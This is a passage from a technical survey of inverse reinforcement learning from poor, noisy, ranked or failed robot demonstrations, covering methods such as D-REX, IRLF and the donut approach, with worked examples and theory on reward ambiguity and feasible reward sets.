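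Handicaps also degraded performance less predictably than noise did. Chen and colleagues report that AIRL policies trained with a sparsity penalty of 1 or 100 performed well, while one trained with a penalty of 10 acted randomly. Labels based on penalty size would put these policies in the wrong order.

### Other ways to make a bad run

More recent robotics papers also create bad examples on purpose, but look for flaws that resemble real mistakes. *PROF* (2025) is the closest to D-REX. It has a language model write candidate reward functions as code, and favors those that score the expert's recordings above noisy copies of them and above a collection of other runs. It adds no noise to the last step of each recording, because doing so could turn a success into a failure or the reverse, making the label wrong. D-REX lacks this protection because its random actions can occur at any step.

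*ReWiND* (2025) creates examples of failure without noise, by playing a video of a successful demonstration up to some point and then running it backwards. A robot that has just grasped a cup then appears to let go of it and back away, which looks like a dropped cup. A reward model trained on such videos is less likely to reward new failures. This method needs only the original recordings, but some mistakes, such as knocking the cup over while reaching for it, don't look like a success in reverse.

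Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) start from that gap in *DenseReward*. They divide picking and placing into five phases (reach, grasp, lift, move and place) and deliberately disrupt particular phases in a simulator. Switching off collision avoidance makes the arm hit the table or the object. Shifting the grasp target makes the gripper miss the object, and random rotations while the arm is moving shake the object loose. Adding small random joint movements at every step, the nearest equivalent of D-REX's noise, produces runs that finish the task clumsily, which they call jitter. In another kind of run, the arm collides with something, plans a new path and succeeds.

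Fang and colleagues label every step of these runs, whereas D-REX ranks whole runs. In a run where the object is dropped, the reward rises until the drop and falls afterwards, so the good steps before the mistake still get credit. They trained a vision-language model on 27,000 episodes, including 12,000 from the simulator, to predict these labels from camera images. Its average error was 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.230 for the best earlier model. Part of that advantage must come from training on the test's labelling scheme. On the real-robot recordings in the test, its error was 0.259. Adding the predicted reward to a simple success signal in reinforcement learning gave similar or better results in simulation.

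The simulator needs no human annotation, but someone has to specify the phases, the ways each can go wrong and how far the reward should fall after each mistake. This requires far more knowledge of the task than D-REX does, but the resulting bad runs differ from the good ones in ways that matter to the goal.

Another option is to rank the policy's own imperfect attempts. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) scores each attempt's progress by comparing it with expert demonstrations, then prefers the attempt with the higher score. It drops pairs with similar scores, much as D-REX drops pairs with similar noise. It compares each attempt with several demonstrations because using only one would penalise valid alternative routes. The expert's behaviour is still the standard, so a poor demonstrator's faults would carry over into the preferences.

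*FailureGen* (2026) makes artificial failures from real ones by transferring the motion from a recorded failure into a scene where the robot had succeeded. It does this with a world model, a network that generates video of what would follow from a given sequence of actions. In a preliminary test, adding the generated videos raised a failure detector's average precision from 0.41 to 0.51, and the detector found 33 of 36 failure intervals instead of 28. The method produces a failure detector, not a cost function, and it needs recorded failures that someone has already identified.

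## Failed attempts: learning from what to avoid

People who demonstrate a difficult task often fail several times before they succeed, and experimenters tend to discard the recordings of the failed attempts. A failed demonstration is an attempt that someone has labelled as missing the goal, for example because a ball landed outside the basket. The label describes one attempt on its own, whereas a rank only compares it with others, so ten ranked runs may all be successes or all be failures.

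Failure labels imply some comparisons. Three successes and four failures give 12 pairs with a known order, because any success ranks above any failure, and T-REX could learn from those pairs. But the labels don't rank the four failures against each other. If all seven attempts failed, a method that learns from rankings would have no pairs to learn from.

### When every attempt fails

Grollman and Billard, in *Donut as I do* (2011), address the harder case in which a robot has to learn from a person who never managed the task. Their companion paper, *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2011), assumes that the person is trying to do the task and to correct for earlier failures. Under these assumptions, the parts of the movement on which all the attempts agree are probably right, and the parts that vary are probably where the errors are.

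The robot's controller sets a velocity for each joint position. The program fits a mixture of bell curves to the positions and velocities in the failed attempts, which gives a distribution over velocities at any position. If the attempts had been successes, the robot would use the average velocity. For failures, the program replaces each bell curve with a "donut", made by subtracting a narrow curve from twice a wider one with the same centre:

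D(x) = 2N(x | μ, Σ/r_α²) − N(x | μ, Σ/r_β²), with r_α < r_β

At full strength in one dimension, the wide curve has twice the standard deviation of the narrow one. The two curves cancel exactly at the centre, so the most likely velocities lie on either side of it. The strength is ε = 1 − 1/(1 + V), where V is the size of the variance in velocity. The robot therefore copies the person where the attempts agree and explores where they differ. If the robot's own attempt fails, the program adds it to the data and the robot tries again.

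The amount of exploration depends on the units, and the better direction can't be inferred from the failure labels. Suppose a coach labels all three of the slow runner's runs as failures, and we fit one bell curve to them, with a mean of 0.8 metres per second. In those units, the variance is 0.107 and ε is only 0.10, so the robot would try about 0.7 or 0.9. In centimetres per second, the variance is about 1,070 and ε is almost 1. If the maximum width is three standard deviations, the robot would then try 1.78 metres per second or run slowly backwards.

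The method works best when failures fall on both sides of the goal, such as one push that is too soft and another that is too hard. If every attempt misses in the same way, the variance is small and the robot repeats the mistake. Even with failures on both sides, a single bell curve would put its hole between them, close to the right answer. Brown and colleagues write that someone must sort the failures by hand into overshoots and undershoots. *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (Grollman and Billard, 2012), the fuller account of the method, pools the attempts and describes no such step. The 2011 paper examined two methods, so the sorting may belong to the other method.

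Grollman and Billard tested the donut method on two tasks, each with one degree of freedom. In FlipUp, a robot arm must strike the overhanging edge of a foam block from below, hard enough to stand it on end without toppling it. In Basket, the arm fires a small catapult to land a ball in a basket. A person first guided the arm through two failed attempts, and the robot then kept trying until it succeeded. The table shows the average number of attempts this took, with standard deviations in brackets where the paper gives them.

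| Learner | FlipUp | Basket |
|---|---|---|
| Donut, no reward | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Donut, with reward | 4.3 (0.5) | 7.7 (0.6) |
| PoWER, with reward | 4.6 (2.2) | 11.0 (5.3) |
| People | 5.2 (3.1) | 3.5 (1.7) |

PoWER is a reinforcement learning method that averages the settings of earlier attempts, weighted by reward, and adds random noise. The donut method did at least as well without any reward, although a person still had to recognise a success and stop the robot. The results are averages over ten pairs of demonstrations for FlipUp but only three for Basket, so the difference on Basket may be due to chance.

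Results were poor on tasks with more dimensions. For these, Grollman and Billard fitted one bell curve over the controller's settings and cut a hole in it at each failed attempt. On a hard search task with a single correct answer, they used six people's failures to compare this curve with the same curve without holes. For one person's eight attempts, finding the answer took an average of 13,000 trials with the plain curve and 274,418 with the holes. Searching around the person's last attempt worked best overall, and for four of the six people individually. That method benefited from the order of the attempts, which the failure labels do not contain.

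A later version did better. *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems* (Rai, de Chambrier and Billard) reports that a robot using this version learned to play ping pong more reliably than any individual demonstrator. But all these methods search for movements that work, without inferring a cost.

### Matching successes and avoiding failures

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, do infer a reward, but their method, IRLF, needs some successes as well. It starts from maximum entropy fitting with a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Let μ(π) be the average feature totals of the learner's policy π, μ_D those of the successes and μ_F those of the failures. Ordinary fitting chooses the most random policy for which μ(π) = μ_D. IRLF keeps that constraint and adds a bonus for being different from the failures:

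maximise H(π) + Σ θ_k z_k − (λ/2) Σ θ_k²

where H is the entropy of the policy's actions, z_k = μ_k(π) − μ_k,F is the gap between the policy and the failures on feature k, and θ_k is a weight that the optimisation also chooses. For any given gaps, the best choice is θ_k = z_k/λ, which turns the last two terms into Σ z_k²/(2λ). The bonus therefore grows with the squared distance from the failures, and a smaller λ makes it count for more.

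Solving the problem with Lagrange multipliers gives each feature two weights, one from the successes and one from the failures, and the learned reward uses their sum:

R(s, a) = Σ (w_k,D + w_k,F) φ_k(s, a)

w_D ← w_D − α(μ(π) − μ_D)

w_F = (μ(π) − μ_F)/λ

Here φ_k is the value of feature k, and α is the step size. The first update is ordinary feature matching. The second raises the reward for features the policy shows more often than the failures did, and lowers the reward for features the policy shows less often. When the two datasets start from different states, the program runs the policy from each set of starting states before making the comparison.

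Suppose the first feature is reaching a table and the second is bumping into someone on the way. Successes average (1, 0) and failures (1, 1), because the failed runs also reached the table. Once the policy matches the successes,

w_F = ((1 − 1)/λ, (0 − 1)/λ) = (0, −1/λ)

so the failures penalise only the bumping.

Partway through training, the separation is less clean. Suppose w_D has reached (2, −2) and the policy can choose each feature independently. Without the failures, it would reach the table 88% of the time and bump into someone 12% of the time. With the failure term at λ = 0.5, it would reach the table 84% of the time and bump into someone 2% of the time. It reaches the table less often because it was already doing so less often than the failed runs, and a further drop increases its distance from them.

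Starting with a large λ and reducing it at each iteration limits this early damage, because the failures have almost no effect on learning at first. Shiarlis and colleagues introduced this annealing to address a different problem, which is that training can oscillate because the failure weights jump to a new value at each iteration while the success weights move gradually.

The failures may have no effect on the final reward. Training converges only when the policy matches the successes, and the policy depends only on the sum of the two weights, w_D and w_F. If only one sum matches the successes, w_D has to cancel whatever w_F adds, so the failures can speed up training but not change its result. They can change the result only for features whose weights the successes leave undetermined, such as an obstacle that no successful run could have met.

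### What the experiments tested

Shiarlis and colleagues first compared IRLF with the ordinary method in a grid world, where a robot has to reach a target while an obstacle moves around. Both learners saw demonstrations from five starting states. The experiment had three versions:

- In the contrasting version, successful runs reached the target and avoided the obstacle, while failed runs sought out the obstacle.
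- In the overlapping version, failed runs sought out both the obstacle and the target.
- In the complementary version, successful runs only sought the target, so only the failures showed that the obstacle mattered.

Over 20 runs of 60 iterations each, IRLF scored higher than the ordinary method on the true reward for success in all three versions. In the complementary version, it also avoided the obstacle better than the successful demonstrations did.

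In the contrasting version, IRLF still outperformed the ordinary method when the number of starting states for successes rose to 50, 200 and 2,000, with the failures still at five. That many successes should leave few weights undetermined, so much of the advantage may come from faster training within the 60 iterations. IRLF's learned reward dipped at the obstacle, where the ordinary method's reward was flat. IRLF also did better on a simulated factory task with 512 states.

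The last test used data from a real telepresence robot. An expert drove it towards a person 47 times while politely avoiding someone else who was walking or standing nearby. For safety, the 59 failures came from a simulator, in which the driver deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood too close. Nobody knew the true reward, so Shiarlis and colleagues applied ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to each dataset and treated the two resulting rewards as the true ones. IRLF did substantially better than the ordinary method at recovering the reward for polite driving. The data were realistic, but the result doesn't show that people would find the learned behaviour polite.

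These failures came either from a simulated policy optimised for a bad reward or from a driver who broke the rules on purpose. They show what to avoid more clearly than the failures of a clumsy driver trying to succeed, which would contain much more good behaviour. IRLF also plans over a finite set of states, about 838,000 for the telepresence robot, so it doesn't apply directly to continuous control.

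### Neural networks and continuous control

Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a deep version of IRLF. A neural network computes the reward from an image of the state. The program treats the outputs of the network's second-last layer as the features and calculates the failure weights for them as before:

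R = g(s) + θ_F · h(s), with θ_F = (h_π − h_F)/λ

Here g(s) is the network's own reward, h(s) is the second-last layer, and h_π and h_F are the averages of h(s) under the current policy and the failures. Because h(s) provides the features, nobody has to choose them by hand. The failures come from the learner's own attempts at parts of the task, and a person demonstrates only the parts the learner fails.

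The method needed fewer demonstration steps than ordinary maximum entropy fitting in three grid worlds and on a car-parking task with about 5,000 states. A shortest-path algorithm generated the demonstrations, but people chose the subgoals. Pan and colleagues didn't test the method without the failure term, so the improvement may come entirely from the subgoals and the extra demonstrations.

*Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Li and Zhang) uses failures to narrow down the possible rewards in continuous state and action spaces. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a condition such as "this action is at least as good as that one" rules out the weights on one side of a plane. The method derives such conditions from failed demonstrations and alternates between learning the reward and the policy, using function approximators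 for both.

Kalinowska, Prabhakar and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodic imitation*, avoid inverse reinforcement learning and build a cost directly from where the demonstrations spent their time. Each demonstration becomes a distribution over states. The program adds the distributions of positive demonstrations and subtracts those of negative ones, which include both honest failures and deliberate examples of what not to do. The robot then minimises

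J = q Σ Λ_k (c_k − φ_k)² + control effort

where c_k and φ_k are Fourier coefficients that describe the robot's own distribution and the target one. The weights Λ_k give priority to broad patterns over fine detail, and q sets how much the match matters.

The data were three successful and three failed attempts by each of 24 novices to swing a simulated cart-pole upright and balance it. Controllers trained on both kinds of attempt kept the pole up longer than either the novices or controllers trained only on successes. In one example, a controller trained only on failures also succeeded, though it took about 20 seconds to bring the pole upright. Failed attempts rarely reach the upright position, so avoiding the states they visited steers the controller towards it. In a task with many dimensions, failures would leave far too many states unvisited for this to help.

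A simulated task in which an arm had to wipe a table around an object allowed a fairer comparison, because both conditions used five demonstrations. The arm sometimes collided when all five were positive, but had no collisions in ten runs when two of the five were negative, with a median success of 100%.

The subtraction can also lower the value of good behaviour. Suppose successful runs spend 50% of their time at the target, 45% over the open table and 5% near an obstacle, while failed runs spend 5%, 45% and 50% in the same places. Subtracting half of each failure percentage from the matching success percentage leaves 47.5 for the target, 22.5 for the open table and −20 for the obstacle. The negative value marks the obstacle as a place to avoid, but the subtraction also halves the value of the open table, where the failed runs did nothing wrong.

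### Which part of the attempt failed?

A robot might carry a cup correctly for 95 steps and drop it on the 96th. Labelling the whole run a failure marks all 96 steps as equally bad, so a learner that avoids everything in failed runs may learn not to pick up the cup. *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification* (Wu and Cao, 2025) trains a network to measure how much the learner's behaviour differs from its past failures, and rewards the difference. It reports results competitive with existing methods. Used alone, such a reward would favour departing from the failed run at the first step, even though the first 95 steps were correct.

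IRLF compares failures with successes to identify what to avoid. If the robot grasps the cup equally often in both, the failure weight on grasping ends near zero. This works less well when a good step appears only in failures. For example, if the robot found a shorter route but then dropped the cup, the shorter route would be penalized. Grollman and Billard instead use the variance between failures. Their method works without successes, but it treats a mistake that every demonstrator makes, such as gripping the cup too low, as correct.

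More detailed labels make it easier to find the steps that caused a failure. CIQL penalises individual movements, and Pan and colleagues use subgoals to trace a failure to one part of the task. If a task has 100 steps in four equal parts and the robot fails only the third, only the 25 steps in that part are suspect. However, someone has to choose the subgoals, and a mistake in one part may only show up in a later one. For example, a bad grip can hold until the robot starts to move.

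Recent methods try to locate the mistake automatically by estimating the chance of success at each moment. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) distinguishes judging whether a state is successful from judging whether an action is likely to lead to a successful state. For example, a good grasp makes success more likely but is not itself a success. With enough runs, the estimate should stay high while the robot carries the cup and decrease when the cup falls.

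*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) trains such a model on camera images and final outcomes, and adds partial credit for near misses. A pretrained network summarises each run, and a clustering algorithm groups the successful ones. A failed run's target depends on how its distance from the nearest group compares with those of the other failures. A sigmoid converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. With a plain sigmoid, an average failure would get 0.5, and one a standard deviation closer to success would get 0.73. This ranks the failures, which the original labels did not. But the scores are relative, so an average failure gets the same score even if every failure was hopeless. A run that looks almost perfect until the cup falls could also score highly.

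*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) argues that models of overall progress or success can miss small errors, and its method learns from retries within an attempt. When an operator fumbles a grasp, backs off and tries again, the retry shows roughly where the mistake was and how to recover from it, information that is missing from a recording that ends at the first mistake.

Another option is to leave failures out. *Dream2Reward* (2026) learns from successful demonstrations how the scene should change at each step, then rewards the robot when the actual change has a similar direction and size. It can penalize a new kind of mistake without any labelled examples of it, but it could also penalize a better way of doing the task.

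*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) shows that an attempt can reveal its goal even if it achieves nothing. The method trains a model on behaviour paired with known rewards, then uses it to infer the reward behind new behaviour. In one test, the demonstrations were gestures that reached towards a goal without picking up or placing anything. Policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82 for closeness to the goal, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward, and none of the imitation methods scored above zero. The method worked on these unfinished gestures because the model's training data included known rewards, and difficult tasks needed many of them.

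## What poor demonstrations can and cannot prove about the cost

Every method so far has used something besides the recordings, such as a coach's ranking, a failure label or an assumption about noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no method can avoid this, because even a complete, error-free record of a person's actions is compatible with any reward unless the learner assumes something about how that person's preferences lead to actions.

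### Several explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward R and a planner p. The planner maps a reward to a policy, so it contains everything about the person's skill, habits and biases. A pair explains an observed policy π whenever p(R) = π.

Suppose the slow runner runs at 0.8 every time. At least three pairs explain this:

- She is rational. Her reward is 1 for running at 0.8 and 0 for any other speed, and her planner picks the action with the highest reward.
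- She is anti-rational. Her reward is −1 for running at 0.8 and 0 for any other speed, and her planner picks the action with the lowest reward.
- She is indifferent. Her reward is 0 for everything, and her planner returns 0.8 whatever the reward.

Her coach would reject all three pairs and say that she wants to go faster but her legs won't let her. This explanation is a fourth pair, with reward v and a planner that never gets above 0.8. All four pairs predict the same runs. The indifferent planner also fits those runs when paired with any other reward, because it ignores the reward it is given.

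These pairs look contrived, but the rational one is close to the record of habit that AIRL produces in its basic form.

Two opposite rewards can also plausibly explain the same behavior. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker and holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat. She calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds that her hand is better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact negatives in this round, and her call is sensible under both.

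Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a learner can do when its observations are compatible with every reward. A policy's regret is the amount by which its return falls short of the best possible return. For any policy the learner adopts, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. The learner can't use its observations to rule out that reward.

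When the planner is unknown, observing the demonstrator in more environments need not help identify the reward, because the rational, anti-rational and indifferent planner-reward pairs can all reproduce whatever the demonstrator does in each new environment. The proofs assume a finite set of actions, but the same constructions work for continuous actions such as motor torques. If the demonstrator is known to be optimal, observing them in a wide enough range of environments can determine the reward, apart from its scale and an added constant. Armstrong and Mindermann credit this result to Amin and Singh.

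### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this rule to pairs, each made up of a cost function and a model of how the demonstrator acts on it. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that the rule favours the wrong pairs.

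Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so the program for any planner-reward pair that explains the behaviour can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The three artificial pairs add only a line or two of code to the policy, which makes them about as short as an explanation can be. A realistic pair has to specify how the person falls short, and by how much. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include that difference and many others like it.

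Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step without proving it, because nobody has a formal definition of a realistic pair. They do prove that simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its negative, since negating both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

The argument also depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character program. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations are short. They also consider changing the complexity measure. Counting running time as well as program length leaves the indifferent pair just as attractive. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three artificial pairs, but not a mixture that uses one of them in some states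 and another in the rest.

They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people want or how they fall short of it that can't be learned from the observations. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

### The assumption behind each kind of information

Maximum entropy fitting also makes a normative assumption, that the probability of the demonstrator choosing a trajectory falls exponentially with its cost. The methods in the previous sections replace or supplement this assumption.

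| Extra information | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Confidence scores | Some of the data is optimal, and the scores pick it out |
| A ranking of runs | Runs that the judge ranks higher have higher true returns |
| The order of a learner's attempts | The learner's changes are attempts to do better |
| Injected noise | The demonstrator does better than chance, and randomness makes things worse |
| Failure labels | The labelled attempts missed the goal |
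| A declared bound | The demonstrator falls short of the best return by no more than the stated amount |

A coach's ranking rules out both the indifferent runner and the anti-rational one, as long as the coach ranks sincerely. But ranking is also behaviour, so the argument about the runner applies to the coach too. A coach who wanted slow running and ranked every run in reverse would produce the same list as one who wanted speed. The ranking still helps because assuming that someone can tell a good run from a bad one is usually safer than assuming that the runner could have run any way she liked.

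### When a learned reward beats the demonstrator

Given such an assumption, the next question is how accurate the learned reward has to be. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for a learned policy to have a higher true return than the demonstrations. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The learned policy beats the demonstrations' average return if

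J(π\*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ)

The left side is the room for improvement. J(π\*) is the best achievable true return, and J(D) is the average true return of the demonstrations.

The ε_Φ on the right measures how differently the learned policy behaves from the optimal one. It is the largest difference between the two policies' expected totals for any single feature.

The last term covers errors in the learned reward, where ‖ε‖ is the largest error in any single state. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and dividing by 1 − γ adds up the errors over a whole run. The factor of 2 allows for the worst case, in which the learned reward is too low wherever the optimal policy goes and too high wherever the learned policy goes.

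With a discount of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, returns can reach 100. An error of 0.01 per state then gives an error term of 2 × 0.01/0.01 = 2. If the demonstrator averages 60 and the best possible return is 90, the gap is 30, so the guarantee holds as long as ε_Φ is below 28. With an error of 0.15 per state, the error term would be 30, which is the entire gap.

The ε_Φ term comes close to assuming the answer, since it is small only if the learned policy already behaves much like the optimal one. The term isn't needed if reinforcement learning finds the best policy under the learned reward. That policy's learned return is at least as high as the optimal policy's, so its true return can be lower only because of errors in the learned reward. The condition is then that the room for improvement exceeds the reward error term.

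A learner can't check either version, because calculating the best true return or the error requires the true reward, which the learner has to infer. The error is also a maximum over all states, including those that no demonstration reached.

The runner example shows that measuring the error only at recorded states can be misleading. Her true reward is −(v − 1.3)², and a robot that optimised r(v) = v did worse than her worst run. Each run is a single step, so there is no discounting, and adding a constant to a reward doesn't change which speed is best. Between her recorded speeds of 0.4 and 1.2, the right constant brings the two rewards within 0.08 of each other. This gives an error term of 0.16, which is less than her average shortfall of 0.36, so the guarantee appears to hold. Over the robot's full range, from 0 to 3, the error term is 4.84, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

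A worse demonstrator is easier to outperform, because almost any sensible policy beats a terrible one. Outperforming the demonstrator is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the program has found what the demonstrator wanted.

### How much a ranking narrows the possibilities

Brown and colleagues also examine how far a ranking reduces reward ambiguity, the existence of many rewards that fit the same data. Their first example shows how little even an optimal demonstration can reveal. A robot can choose between three actions, each leading to a different state. One state is the best, and one of the other two is far worse than the other. An expert always goes to the best state, which is consistent with a reward of 1 there and 0 in the other two. If the best state later became unreachable, a robot that had learned this reward would be indifferent between the remaining two. A ranking of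 all three states would have shown it which of those two to prefer.

Ambiguity can be measured as the volume of all the feature weights that remain possible. By this measure, a ranking of every possible policy provably leaves no more ambiguity than knowing the optimal policy. That ranking has the optimal policy at the top, so it contains everything an optimal demonstration would reveal and more. A ranking of poor runs lacks the optimal policy, so the proof gives no guarantee for it.

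Their last result concerns how quickly comparisons reduce the volume. If run j is better than run i, then

w · (Φ_j − Φ_i) > 0

where w is the list of weights and Φ holds each run's feature totals. This keeps the weights on one side of a plane through zero and excludes those on the other side, which is why Brown and colleagues call it a half-space constraint. If the planes are random, each one removes about half of the wrong candidates that remain. Removing x% of them takes

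k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

constraints. For 99%, k is 6.6, so seven comparisons are enough.

Real comparisons aren't random, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that sampling random constraints is infeasible in practice. Ranking the runner's three runs gives three comparisons. With features v and v², every possible reward is, ignoring scale, a direction in the plane of the two weights. Three random constraints would leave about 12.5% of these directions, but her three comparisons leave 46% because they rule out nearly the same ones. Any number of extra runs at speeds between 0.4 and 1.2, with faster always ranked above slower, would still leave at least 42%, including both r(v) = v and r(v) = −(v − 1.3)².

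The volume of rewards left after a set of comparisons is also a poor guide to how much those rewards disagree. Seven random comparisons would remove 99% of the volume, but the remaining 1% could still contain rewards that favour completely different behaviour. If a network's last layer has 1,000 weights, those weights can change in at least 993 independent directions without affecting any of the seven comparisons.

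D-REX's noisy runs add some variety, but they all fall between one cloned policy and random movement, so comparisons among them probably overlap a good deal too.

### Keeping every reward that fits

The methods described so far each choose one reward from the many that fit the demonstrations. Another approach is to describe the feasible reward set, which contains every reward consistent with the demonstrations and the learner's assumptions about them. An engineer can then see which rewards remain possible before choosing one.

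Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, use this approach to work out what poor demonstrators add to an optimal one. Their motivating example is a racing company with recordings of professionals, test drivers and young drivers in training. The company mainly wants to recover the professionals' reward, but it also knows roughly how much worse the other drivers are. The paper assumes that the learner observes one optimal expert and several worse ones. For each worse expert i, the learner is given a bound ξ_i on how far that expert's expected return falls below the optimal expert's, from any starting state.

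In the simplest case, the optimal expert takes action A₁ in some state and a worse expert takes A₂, and they behave identically afterwards. The optimal expert's choice shows that r(A₁) ≥ r(A₂). The bound on the worse expert adds

r(A₁) − r(A₂) ≤ ξ

With rewards between 0 and 1, the first condition allows half of all possible pairs of values. If ξ is 0.1, the two conditions together allow only 9.5%. The worse expert's choice can't have lost much reward, so A₂ must be nearly as good as A₁.

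A worse expert is therefore most informative when they behave very differently from the optimal expert but perform almost as well. An expert who behaves identically to the optimal one adds no information. Neither does one whose suboptimality bound is 1/(1 − γ) or more, since no policy can fall short of the optimum by more than that. The bounds limit how bad an action can be if a worse expert takes it and the optimal expert never does. Poiani and colleagues also prove that the set is statistically harder to estimate than with a single expert.

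### Doing without an optimal demonstrator

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement for an optimal expert. Each demonstrator has a declared bound on how far their return falls short of the best possible return, and the learner keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators are within their bounds. Halving a reward halves every shortfall, so the bounds are meaningful only if the reward's scale is fixed. Kim and colleagues fix it by requiring the rewards for all state-action pairs to be non-negative and add up to 1. They also assume that the bounds exclude none of the rewards the learner is trying to recover.

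Each bound adds linear constraints, so standard linear programming can search the set of rewards that satisfy them. Adding a demonstrator shrinks this set if the demonstrator would exceed their bound under at least one of the remaining rewards, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

Kim and colleagues measure how close the set is to the right answer by calculating how far the policy that is optimal under the true reward falls short under each reward in the set. They call the largest shortfall the gap. If the gap is zero, that policy is optimal under every remaining reward. They prove two results about the gap.

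The first applies when some demonstrator, or some mixture of them, behaves almost optimally. If d is the occupancy measure of the mixture, d\* that of the optimal policy and ε the correspondingly averaged bound, then

gap ≤ ‖d − d\*‖₁ + ε

where the first term adds up the differences in how often the two visit each state and action. A mixture that spends 10% of its time on wrong actions, and otherwise matches the optimal policy, differs from it by 0.2. With a bound of 0.05, the gap is at most 0.25.

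The second result doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator. Call a reward wrong if the optimal policy falls more than δ short under it, and correct if the optimal policy is optimal under it. The theorem requires every wrong reward to have a matching demonstrator and correct reward that meet two conditions:

- Under the correct reward, the demonstrator's shortfall is within δ of their declared bound.
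- The optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator is greater under the wrong reward than under the correct one.

We can remove a wrong reward from the set if the demonstrator's suboptimality under that reward exceeds their bound. If we can remove every wrong reward this way, the gap is at most δ.

This needs more than for every correct action to appear in some recording, though Kim and colleagues describe it as needing only "sufficient coverage". Under the reverse of the true reward, the policy that is optimal for the true reward does worse than every demonstrator. It therefore has no lead over any of them, and the second condition always fails. As a result, the theorem can't give a δ smaller than that policy's shortfall under the reversed reward. In a single choice between two actions, with no optimal demonstrator, the shortfall can be 1, the largest possible value, in which case the theorem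 guarantees nothing. The reversed reward was also one of the difficulties Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

A small gap doesn't guarantee a good policy either. Suppose the learned reward is 0.49 for the right action and 0.51 for the wrong one. The optimal policy's gap is then only 0.02, but a program that optimised this reward would choose the wrong action every time.

### The flat reward

A reward that gives every state and action the same value is always in the feasible set. Every policy is optimal under it, so no demonstrator exceeds their suboptimality bound. Measured by the gap, it is also perfectly recovered, because the truly optimal policy is optimal under this reward too. This reward is the indifferent runner's reward plus a constant.

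Kim and colleagues recognise that a solver may return the flat reward and suggest three remedies. One is to specify that one demonstrator beats another by at least some margin, which excludes the flat reward. Another is to penalise actions that no demonstrator took. This assumes that the demonstrators didn't want any behaviour missing from the recordings, the same assumption that caused the problem in the slow runner's case.

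The remedy in their grid-world experiment is to choose the reward from the feasible set that puts the demonstrators' average return furthest above that of a baseline policy. The baseline should be much worse than the demonstrators, and a random policy will do if nothing better is available. D-REX similarly assumes the demonstrator does better than chance.

### Two cases where fitting one reward fails

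Kim and colleagues also prove that maximum entropy and ranking methods can still have a large error in cases where, by the paper's first theorem, the gap can be made as small as desired. Each proof uses an example with a single choice between a few actions.

In the maximum entropy case, one demonstrator nearly always takes the right action and others always take the wrong one. The method assigns each demonstrator a fixed noise level and then fits one reward to everyone's choices. Suppose the good demonstrator is right 99 times out of 100, there are two bad ones, and all three have the same noise level, β = 1. The fitted reward is then about 0.7 higher for the wrong action than for the right one. If the good demonstrator's declared bound is 0.01, the feasible set allows the wrong action's reward to be only about 0.01 higher. Giving the bad demonstrators higher noise levels reduces their influence,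 but a large enough number of them will always make the fitted reward favor the wrong action.

The comparison depends on the declared bound, which the feasible-set method uses to identify reliable demonstrators. The proof also assumes that the noise levels are fixed before the reward is fitted, so it doesn't cover IRLEED, which estimates them along with each demonstrator's bias. A program that optimised the feasible reward that is 0.01 higher for the wrong action would make the same mistake as one that used the maximum entropy reward.

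In the ranking case, there are three actions. One demonstrator always takes the right action, two middling ones nearly always take a second action, and a bad one always takes the third. The ranking method learns that each of the other three demonstrators beats the bad one. The rewards must sum to 1, and two of the three comparisons favour the second action, so the best fit gives that action all the reward and the right action none.

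However, the proof leaves out the comparison between the optimal demonstrator and the middling ones. If the training comparisons also ranked the optimal demonstrator above both, the same loss would put the right action first. T-REX normally has a complete ranking, which would include those pairs. The example shows that incomplete comparisons can mislead a ranking method, but it doesn't show that ranking methods fail when the ranking is complete.

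### The grid-world test

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20 × 20 grid in which the robot has to reach one corner. Twenty portals each carry it from one square to another, and the optimal policy uses only those that help. In the harder version, every demonstrator knows a single portal and otherwise takes the best route that ignores portals. Adding demonstrators therefore covers more portals without adding one who is better overall. In the easier version, each new demonstrator knows one more portal than the last, so the twentieth is optimal.

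The table shows the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps. Lower is better.

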